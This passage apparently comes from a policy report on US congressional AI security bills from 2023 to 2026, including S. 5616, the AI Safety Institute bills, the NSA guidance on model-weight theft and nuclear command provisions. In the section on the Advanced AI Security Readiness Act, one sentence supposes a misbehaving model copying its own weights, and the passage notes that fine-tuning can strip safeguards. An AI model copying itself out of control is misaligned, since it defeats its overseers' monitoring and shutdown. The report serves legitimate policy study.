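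A few months earlier, groups that favor open-weight AI, such as Mozilla, had opposed a California bill meant to prevent AI from aiding bioweapons development and other catastrophes. Google and eight of the state's Democrats in Congress also opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

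S. 5616 counted publishing a model's weights as deploying it. Users who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. If reviewers took that into account, a powerful open model might never have passed, however carefully its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The April framework had at least set aside a tier of licenses for low-risk open models.

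The bill could also have affected people who only modify open models, because its definition of a developer included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose. A graduate student who downloaded and fine-tuned such a model might have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards and run the government's evaluation before posting the result online.

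The best reply is that the threshold excluded the open models of the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, under half the threshold. A larger open model would presumably have passed review if it gave people no more help with weapons than the baseline. If it gave more help, the case for a review was stronger than for a closed model, because released weights can't be recalled. This reply doesn't address the graduate student's case, though, and the senators could have exempted people who make small changes to a model that the office had already reviewed.

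The most far-reaching objection is to the government's veto itself. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports restricting the release of dangerous models but warns that requiring government approval could be challenged under the First Amendment and administrative law. A developer might argue, for example, that publishing a model's weights is speech and that the government cannot require permission to speak. Courts are especially suspicious of restrictions imposed on speech in advance.

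A veto also gives the administration power over particular companies. The Under Secretary would serve a President who might have friends or enemies in the industry, and would have to judge whether a company had "sufficiently" reduced a risk. The first appeal would go to the Under Secretary's boss. The bill did not provide for court review, although a company could probably still have sued under general administrative law.

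The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, defended the bill's design in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). It described the 90-day deadline and "presumption of approval" as friendly to business, and argued that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation".

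The sponsors' press release also used the phrase "presumption of approval," which does not appear in the bill. The bill's default had much the same effect, because a model would have been legal to release unless the Under Secretary made a specific finding against it. If the office did nothing, the model could still be released. The bill did not include a stronger provision, such as a rule that a missed deadline counts as approval.

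The narrow list of risks was another protection. An Under Secretary could not have banned a chatbot for its political opinions or for competing with a favored company without inventing a weapons risk. Congress would also have received the scoring rubrics and an annual count of the office's reviews and their outcomes, which might have revealed a pattern of favoritism. For someone worried about government power, the limits that frustrated MIRI were probably among the bill's best features.

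### Fifteen days in the Senate

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, despite its national security title and findings. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists introduction as the bill's only action. The bill died without advancing further when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 15 days after the senators filed it.

No committee could realistically have held a hearing and a markup in that time. The easiest alternative, adding the bill to that year's defense act, was also closed because the Senate had approved the act's final text on December 18, one day before the bill was introduced. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged in its statement that the bill came too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025.

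The sponsors seem to have known this. Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. According to Romney and Moran, the group spent several months on the text and took comments from the technology industry and the government. Because senators never had to take a position on the security argument, we can infer very little from the bill's failure about whether they found it convincing.

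Romney had not run for reelection and left the Senate on January 3, 2025. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed, and any of them could have reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, but none appears to have done so. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed dozens of pending bills that would restrict AI developers and users, and none had the same name as S. 5616. The tracker is selective, so this is good evidence but not proof.

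Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, by contrast, planned to reintroduce their own bill from the 118th Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Their bill concerned voluntary standards and was much easier for a Republican Congress to support. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act went further than Biden's reporting rule, which had already been rescinded, so its prospects were poor. The loss of Romney, its lead sponsor and one of only two Republicans on the bill, probably hurt its chances too.

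Several of its main ideas appeared again in other lawmakers' proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would also require federal evaluation of advanced models, but by the Energy Department. Its minimum fine would be $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, whereas the 2024 bill made that amount the maximum. The closest match is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act of 2026. Steptoe's summary describes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, fines of up to $1 million a day, and a power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power extends to models a company uses only internally, which the 2024 bill left out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models.

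The Trump administration adopted a voluntary version of the review. In June 2026 the President signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for 30 days of review, a third of the time S. 5616 allowed, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Hoover Institution notes that the order expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

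These resemblances don't prove that anyone copied the 2024 bill. Daily fines are common in federal law, and Commerce is an obvious department in which to put an AI regulator. Later drafters could also have taken the idea of a government veto from Alstott's 2023 testimony or from the many experts who held the same view.

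## The AI Safety Institute and accountability bills of 2023 and 2024

While Romney's group was still working on its text, other members of the 118th Congress were getting AI bills through committee with arguments about standards and accountability. Two of the bills would have written the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, into law. A third would have put duties on companies that use AI for decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and criminal justice. Committees approved all three between July and September 2024, so each got further than the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, but neither chamber voted on any of them.

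### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The institute grew out of Biden's 2023 executive order, which the next president could cancel. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and MeriTalk reported that the institute's future was in doubt unless Congress acted. Its funding was also uncertain. By early January 2024, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young had asked for $10 million to establish it, according to Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024).

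On April 18, 2024, two days after Romney's group published its framework, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178. Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Commerce Committee. By December the bill's nine sponsors were four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent.

The committee's version of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute, which would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute would use information that was public or that companies chose to share. Although the bill placed requirements on agencies, it gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, so companies could decline to take part.

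NIST and the Energy Department would also have run a seven-year testing program, with access to the national laboratories' computers and, if necessary, their classified facilities. Developers could have volunteered their models for testing. The program would have had to give priority to security weaknesses, including CBRN hazards and a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Officials would also have had to consider how the tests would apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Romney's bill left out most of these models.

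Cantwell and Young had wanted a more active institute. Under their April text, it would "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", conduct red-teaming where its director thought fit, and write guidelines for tracking harm caused by AI systems. The committee's version has it "assessing" systems and "supporting" red-teaming. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, objected to such indirect wording. The nonprofit wanted the federal institute to run tests itself because companies were unlikely to do some of them on their own.

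### An accountability bill with fines

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, with four colleagues on November 15, 2023 (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, 2023). Thune described it as "basic rules of the road" to protect consumers while limiting government intervention (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024).

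The bill did bind companies. The version that U.S. Congress printed in December 2024 sorts AI systems by what people use them for:

- "High-impact" systems make decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. An organization using one would send the Commerce Department a transparency report before putting it into use, and another every year.
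- "Critical-impact" systems collect biometric data without consent, help run critical infrastructure or inform criminal justice decisions. An organization using one would assess its risks at least 30 days before release, and later certify that it met federal testing standards.

A violation could cost up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, the Commerce Secretary could ban the organization from deploying such systems. The committee had toughened the original bill's enforcement by adding a power to investigate and extending the possible ban to high-impact systems.

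Even so, the government would have had little say over a critical-impact system before it went into use. The report on the risk assessment was due 90 days after the assessment, so the department might first have read it two months after release. The bill also barred the Secretary from blocking a release because of that report. The definitions covered a system only if its use posed a significant risk to safety or violated people's rights. A bank would be unlikely to declare that its loan software violated anyone's rights, so many companies could have decided that the reporting duty didn't apply to them.

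S. 3312 was the strictest of the three bills, but it was hardly a frontier AI bill. The main duty for a company like OpenAI would have been to give business customers the information they needed for their own reports, such as the model's size, training data and known risks. The fines applied to organizations that use AI systems, not to companies that only develop them. A chatbot that explained how to culture a dangerous virus would have triggered none of the bill's requirements, because nobody was using it to make a listed decision.

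### Cruz and the July 2024 markup

The Commerce Committee took up both Senate bills on July 31, 2024. It had pulled S. 4178 from a scheduled markup in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments.

An amendment from Senator Ted Cruz would have replaced the whole text of S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations found in Biden's executive order and similar documents, and a requirement that Congress approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that the amendment had no cosponsors on the eve of the markup.

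At the markup, Cruz argued that the bill would make permanent the powers Biden had given NIST, through an institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". A Republican aide had told Axios much the same thing, pointing to people who had left technology companies for government jobs. Cantwell replied that the institute was already developing voluntary tests, and that the bill would bring company and government experts together to write voluntary standards.

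The committee kept the Cantwell-Young text but accepted several of Cruz's smaller amendments. One required the President, within seven days of enactment, to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas. The list includes the claim that one race or sex is superior to another and the idea that developers should check whether their systems harm some groups more than others. The Future of Life Institute warned that the ban could stop agencies, including the new AI Safety Institute, from doing useful research. Another amendment required yearly audits of outside fellows and contractors working on AI under the act, including who paid them.

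The committee then approved S. 4178 and S. 3312 by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so it's unclear how many shared Cruz's view. The only AI bill to get a recorded vote that day was the CREATE AI Act, on computing resources for researchers, which passed 19 to 7.

There had been no recorded fight when the committee approved fines for companies that use AI, while the loudest objections were to an institute with no power over anyone. If opposition simply followed the burden on business, one would expect the reverse. Cruz's complaint was mostly about Biden's executive order and the people carrying it out.

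### The House version

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497, on September 9, 2024, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Its other original sponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two most senior members of the House Science Committee, Republican chair Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren. The committee approved it two days later. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) reported that all nine AI bills on the agenda passed by voice vote. American Institute of Physics' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists no action on the bill after the committee's approval.

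Like S. 4178, the House bill would have set up a testing center at NIST with no enforcement power. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). But the two bills differed enough that the House and Senate would have had to negotiate a common text.

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
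|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Money for the office | No amount stated | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Experts NIST could hire outside the normal process | 30, until the end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Expiry | Testing program ends after seven years; institute has no end date | Ends after six years |
| Information that companies share | Only the institute may see confidential material | No government may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

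Safety advocates objected most to the last row. If a developer had given the House bill's center test results showing that its model could help someone build a weapon, no federal or state regulator could have used those results to regulate the developer. The Future of Life Institute called the rule "highly risky". The sponsors presumably thought companies would share nothing without it. That reasoning has some merit, because a company with no duty to cooperate will not hand over evidence against itself.

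The speed of the House markup reflects the sponsors' positions more than the strength of their arguments. Lucas, a sponsor of H.R. 9497, set the committee's agenda. Cantwell, a sponsor of S. 4178, had the same power in her committee, but Romney's bill had no such advantage.

### The attempt to finish before January 2025

By August 2024, observers expected that the Senate bills would have to be attached to larger legislation to pass. Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that little floor time remained and that Schumer probably planned to attach AI provisions to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. DLA Piper named the NDAA as a possible vehicle.

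On October 21, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (2024) led more than 60 organizations in a letter to the four party leaders in Congress. They asked the two chambers to agree on a final bill for the institute before the Congress ended. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did the defense companies Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Groups that usually want stricter rules than the industry does also signed, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice.

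Such a broad coalition was possible because neither bill required anything of the companies, which would have gained a stable testing partner and a say in the standards. The safety groups would have gained an office that a later Congress could strengthen.

Congress did not act on the letter. The defense act that the Senate approved on December 18 did not establish the institute, and it is unclear how hard the sponsors pressed to include it. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 and S. 3312 to the Senate that day, 20 weeks after the committee had voted on them. The Congressional Budget Office released its cost estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the same day. All three bills died on January 3.

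There was no floor vote to show why the legislation failed. Lack of time was certainly part of the reason, but Axios reported that the Senate markup had been delayed repeatedly over policy as well as scheduling, so opposition caused some of the delay. By comparison, the differences between the two texts look easy to settle.

The November election probably mattered most. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee. A Republican who could accept a voluntary institute had little reason to approve it in December under Biden's name when the party could write its own version a few weeks later. The new administration kept the office but renamed it, which suggests that its connection to Biden had been a bigger problem than its work.

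Adding the institute to the NDAA would have been easier in the House, where Lucas could have written the waiver letter, than in the Senate, where Cruz could have objected to a floor amendment.

Lawmakers kept using the bills' texts after that Congress ended. A later draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had sponsored S. 4178, reuses many of that bill's section headings, and S. 3312 was a starting point for Senate talks in 2026.

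### Security arguments for the standards bills

These bills are an imperfect comparison group because their supporters also appealed to national security. In their October letter, the companies and advocacy groups called the institute's work essential to American "innovation, leadership, and national security". An earlier letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, warned of losing leadership to "allies and adversaries alike". *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, presented S. 4178 as a way to stay ahead in a global race.

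Most of this was an argument about competition. It involved allies because Britain or Japan could write technical standards before the United States did, which would be a commercial loss more than a threat to life. Romney's group, by contrast, argued that a model might help someone kill people. Judging by its title and its sponsors' statements, S. 4178 was mainly about innovation and voluntary standards, so it is only loosely a safety-framed bill. S. 3312 is the clearest safety-framed bill of the three, and it exempted systems used solely by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

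S. 4178 also addressed national security. Its testing program gave priority to the same weapons and cyber risks that Romney's bill would have made companies test for. The bill barred organizations under the control of certain foreign governments from using the AI Safety Institute's resources, and it kept China out of the institute's international partnerships until China met its trade commitments. But its secrecy rule had no exception for national security, and the Future of Life Institute said the AI Safety Institute should be able to pass dangerous findings to the Defense Department and Homeland Security.

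The House bill has since reappeared with "security" in its title. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes it as strengthening the government's approach to securing AI systems. The bill's official statement of purpose opens with the same words as the 2024 bill's, about a center to ensure American leadership in AI research. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9363 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) says the bill was introduced on June 18, 2026 and lists no step after its referral to the Science Committee, which had approved the earlier version in two days.

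## The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025

In June 2025 four House members proposed a bill on the narrower danger that a foreign government might steal an advanced American AI model. H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have required the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to write an "AI Security Playbook" on preventing such thefts. Six months later Congress enacted a weaker version of the idea, without the playbook's name, deadlines or most ambitious parts.

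The bill's sponsors led their parties on two House panels that deal with national security: Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) and Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) on the Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) on the select committee on China.

### Why someone would steal a model's weights

A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, encode its core capabilities, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Jeff Alstott, who had testified to the Senate in 2023, helped write the report. A frontier developer spends months computing the weights on expensive chips, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

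Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a portable drive and would take under two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Meta lets anyone download these weights, but a closed model's weights are just as easy to copy once someone has gained access to them.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer can't switch the stolen copy off. The thief still needs advanced chips, though far fewer than it takes to train the model from scratch. Theft would also defeat most other kinds of oversight. For example, a government veto over releases, like the one in S. 5616, can't keep a model from people who already have it.

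The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind American AI, and argued that the real risk was the theft of models that American companies had not yet released. If the estimates were right, one successful theft could have erased most of the American lead in models, at least for a while.

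Guarding the weights isn't enough. An engineer can take a better training method to a competitor without copying any files, and RAND devoted a later report to protecting these "algorithmic insights". A competitor can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Anyone with an ordinary account can collect those answers, so a company could lose some of the value of its weights even if it guarded them perfectly.

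### What would have gone into the playbook

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act defined "technology theft" as any unauthorized acquisition or copying of models, weights, designs or core insights. The definition listed cyberattacks, insiders, "exploitation of public interfaces" (which would probably include distillation) and side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from physical traces such as a computer's power use. It covered theft by governments and "other highly resourced actors", so the playbook could also have dealt with a rich criminal group.

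The bill covered advanced AI with "critical capabilities" that the NSA's director judged would pose a grave national security threat in the wrong hands. Its examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in CBRN matters, cyber offense, autonomy, persuasion, research and development, or self-improvement. The bill set no compute threshold.

The loose definition did little harm here because the bill had no consequences for a company whose model met it. In a bill with fines, it would be a serious flaw, because a company couldn't be sure whether the law applied to its model. The list of capabilities is broader than the one in S. 5616, whose office could not have required tests for autonomy or persuasion. But H.R. 3919 treated these abilities only as reasons to protect a model from theft. It offered no remedy if a developer's own model was dangerously autonomous.

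The NSA would have developed the playbook through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The first three parts were fairly conventional and would have covered weaknesses in AI data centers and companies, the components and information that would help a thief most, and ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks.

The other two parts went much further. The NSA would have had to identify any levels of security that companies could reach only with "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. It would then have analyzed what that involvement might look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. The analysis would have had to consider security clearances, insider threats, counterintelligence and emergency plans.

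The bill would have had an intelligence agency study how the government might build frontier AI itself, or at least bring its development under government security. The sponsors evidently expected some alarm, because they added a clause under which nothing in the part on security levels authorized or required regulation or enforcement.

The bill would have allowed the playbook to include a classified annex with intelligence assessments and detailed methods, but it would have required an unclassified portion with general guidelines that the NSA could give to companies. Congress's two Intelligence committees would have received a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a final report, which had to include a public version, within 270 days.

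To prepare all this, the bill required the NSA to consult prominent AI developers and researchers by reviewing companies' security documents, interviewing experts, holding roundtables and visiting the places where companies develop AI. The NSA also had to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect AI models from foreign governments. The sponsors didn't name one, but RAND, which runs several such centers, closely fits the description. The bill also exempted the consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. The exemption made sense for discussions of security weaknesses, but it would also have made it harder for outsiders to see how much influence the companies had.

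### Advice that companies could ignore

The bill placed no binding duty on developers, who could have declined the interviews, refused the visit and ignored the playbook. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, described the bill as "implementing cybersecurity standards", but the text contained no mandatory standards. Under S. 5616, by contrast, developers could have faced fines for violating the federal cybersecurity standards.

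The bill directed the NSA to "assess and anticipate" what advanced systems could do, but only through documents, interviews, meetings and visits, not by testing models. To decide whether a particular model counted as a grave threat if stolen, the director would in practice have needed test results from the model's developer or from an office such as CAISI.

Voluntary advice could still have been useful. Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, and the NSA knows things about foreign spying that companies can't learn elsewhere. But strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. A developer acting in its own interest might therefore spend less on security than would be best for the country, even with an excellent playbook.

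### What the sponsors and safety advocates wanted

The House sponsors justified the bill almost entirely by citing competition with China. LaHood said the Chinese Communist Party was "aggressively targeting" American AI, and Moolenaar said the United States "must win the AI race". Their background note pointed to evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used "illegal distillation techniques" on American models. A playbook on guarding data centers would do little to stop distillation, which may break an AI company's terms of service, though it is less clear whether it breaks the law.

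Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also backed S. 5616, gave the bill its clearest support from the AI safety side. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill a "first step toward hardening lab security", according to MacKenzie in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*. The group cited research by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which found that cheap sabotage could disable leading American labs for months and that attackers could steal their models' weights. The group also said that independent experts estimated the country was years away from being able to protect weights against a well-funded state attack.

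Carson also spoke of protecting American innovation, so in public he and the sponsors sounded much alike. They differed more in what they expected from the playbook. The sponsors wanted to keep an American lead, and a good playbook might have satisfied them, but Carson's group wanted the labs to become secure, which would take years of work after the NSA finished writing it.

Someone mainly worried about loss of control could also support the bill because restrictions that stop an employee from copying the weights might make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself. Neither the sponsors nor Carson made that argument, and the bill's definition of a threat referred to governments and other well-funded groups.

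Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced the Senate companion, S. 3202, on November 19, 2025. In his office's announcement, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Kelly connected the bill to a broader plan for AI that is "safe, transparent, and accountable". Otherwise, both senators justified the bill by citing foreign threats, as the House members had.

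The senators' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) was the more cautious bill. It replaced the word "playbook" with "guidance", though FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* kept the old term. It dropped the study of a government AI project and limited the NSA's review of company documents to public ones, but it added the threats of sabotage and attacks on the AI supply chain, which includes training data, software and the computers that run a model. It also called for classified materials for briefing companies.

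### How the playbook became guidance

The House referred H.R. 3919 only to its Intelligence Committee. LaHood and Gottheimer sat on that committee, and Young and Kelly sat on its Senate counterpart. The sponsors could therefore try to add their text to the annual intelligence authorization act, without needing floor time for a separate bill or a waiver from a Commerce committee.

The Senate Intelligence Committee finished its bill first, in July 2025, and did not include a playbook in it. According to the committee's report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the bill instead directed the NSA's center to establish a research test-bed for AI security work with frontier companies and researchers.

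On September 10 the House Intelligence Committee approved its own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) by voice vote, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Section 411, titled "AI security playbook," copies H.R. 3919 almost word for word, including the study of a government project. The committee gave the NSA more time, with reports due after 180 days and one year, and told it to consult CAISI and several departments where appropriate.

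The two committees then negotiated a common text, which Congress included in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 6601 requires "security guidance" on protecting AI but does not mention a playbook.

| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
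| Dangers | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | Governments and other well-funded groups | Governments and other well-funded groups | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Study of a secure government AI project | Required | None | None |
| Consulting AI companies | Required | Required | Optional |
| Progress report to Congress | 90 days | 180 days | None |
| Final report to Congress | 270 days | 365 days | None |
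| Version for the public | Required | Required | Not required |

Congress enacted the bill's central task, but not the playbook as the House sponsors had designed it. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary, and strategies against cyberattacks. It must also "publish" the result, but the director decides who receives it and may issue it in classified form.

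The negotiators also left out the bills' definitions. The law does not define "technology theft", so it is unclear whether the guidance has to address distillation. It doesn't mention model weights or insiders either, although any competent guide to the subject would cover both.

Much of the wording resembles the Senate bill's, including the references to sabotage and to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. Young and Kelly had filed S. 3202 29 days before the defense act became law. The negotiators may have borrowed from the bill, or the senators may have filed language that was already under discussion.

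The committees did not publicly explain the cuts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* discusses the next section of the law, on the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, but not section 6601. The committees may have dropped the deadlines to reduce paperwork, since the same act repeals or changes other reporting requirements. The study of a government AI project was probably harder to agree on, and the Senate sponsors had already left it out. The statement refers to a classified annex, so the NSA may have more detailed instructions that are not public.

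Neither standalone bill moved past introduction, and AGORA's copies of H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 from early 2026 still list them as proposed. Congress enacted their main idea through another bill. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had taken place within the annual defense bill. The negotiators rewrote so much of the text that a computer comparing five-word sequences might miss the match with the original bills.

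The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act required nothing of companies, yet it lost its deadlines and its most far-reaching study before it became law. The security argument and convenient committees were not enough to keep those stronger provisions in the bill.

### Whether the NSA has delivered

Section 6601 adds a task to the law that established the AI Security Center, AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. That law already required the center to write guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and it allowed the director to add other functions. The NSA could therefore have written advice on model theft without a new law. Congress has now required it to do so, but set no deadline. The director may close the center from December 2027, but must report the reasons to the Intelligence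 committees at least six months beforehand.

Public information does not make clear whether the NSA has delivered the guidance. The closest candidate is a document on AI supply chain risks that the agency released in March 2026. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, it covers training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services, and warns of poisoned data and attacks that extract data from a model. This overlaps with the supply-chain part of section 6601, so the NSA may regard it as partial delivery. In April the agency also joined Australian and other agencies in publishing advice on adopting AI agents (NSA, 2026), which is a different subject from protecting a developer's weights.

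The NSA could also have given selected companies classified guidance, which the law allows. Under the deadlines in H.R. 3919, Congress would have received a final report, with a public version, by September 14, 2026. Under the deadline in the House committee's bill, the report would be due on December 18, 2026. Without either deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether the work is late.

The Senate Intelligence Committee appears to have considered the government's efforts inadequate. In its August 2026 *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in engaging leading AI companies about foreign spying. It directed counterintelligence officials and the FBI to develop a strategy for briefing the companies and exchanging information with them.

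The committee's fiscal 2027 bill would also have the NSA's center run a three-year pilot program to share threat intelligence with frontier developers. It would revive the research test-bed from the Senate's 2025 bill, which the center would run for company and academic researchers doing security work, including testing models before release.

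## Other security measures on advanced AI that Congress passed or dropped, 2024 to 2025

The NSA guidance was one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act, and Congress had put several others in the act for fiscal 2025. Nearly all of them assign work to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The main exception is a set of purchasing rules that could make AI developers guard their models more closely if they sell to the military. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited American companies' chip sales to China, but Congress dropped it.

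### Human control of nuclear weapons

In spring 2023 Senator Edward Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Representative Ted Lieu (D-California) proposed a law to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Markey's Senate bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined this as human control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

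The Pentagon already had a similar policy. In its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A funding ban would have prevented a later administration from dropping that policy on its own.

Lieu's bill had five Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Neither version became law, but in December 2024 Congress enacted a softer provision on the same subject, Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. It is now US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", such as the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

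Section 1638 kept the central principle but dropped the funding ban, the definition of human control and the rule on choosing targets. An official who defied a funding ban would break federal spending law, but Section 1638 has no penalty, and the word "should" leaves the Pentagon room to interpret it.

The enacted text is broader than Markey's bill in one respect, because it covers the systems that check whether an order really comes from the country's leaders as well as autonomous weapons. But Congress praised AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks. Neither text rules out using AI to detect incoming missiles, and a false report from such a system could mislead a president who remained in full control of the launch.

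In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which worked with the Armed Services committees on the provision, called it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode wrote that the policy keeps the final authorization "firmly under human control", but what Congress enacted is weaker than that.

The same act gave new duties to a Pentagon council on AI. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, the council must assess AI models for national security risks, plan how to keep adversaries from accessing them without authorization, and recommend new laws or other action. These duties resemble part of what Romney's group wanted from a Commerce Department office, but the council has no power to make developers cooperate.

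### A committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence

In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* bill (U.S. Senate, 2025), which proposed a Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The bill went to Rounds's committee, and five months later Congress enacted a version of it as Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act.

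The final text calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. It still refers to AGI several times but never defines the term. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that an earlier version of the defense bill included a definition.

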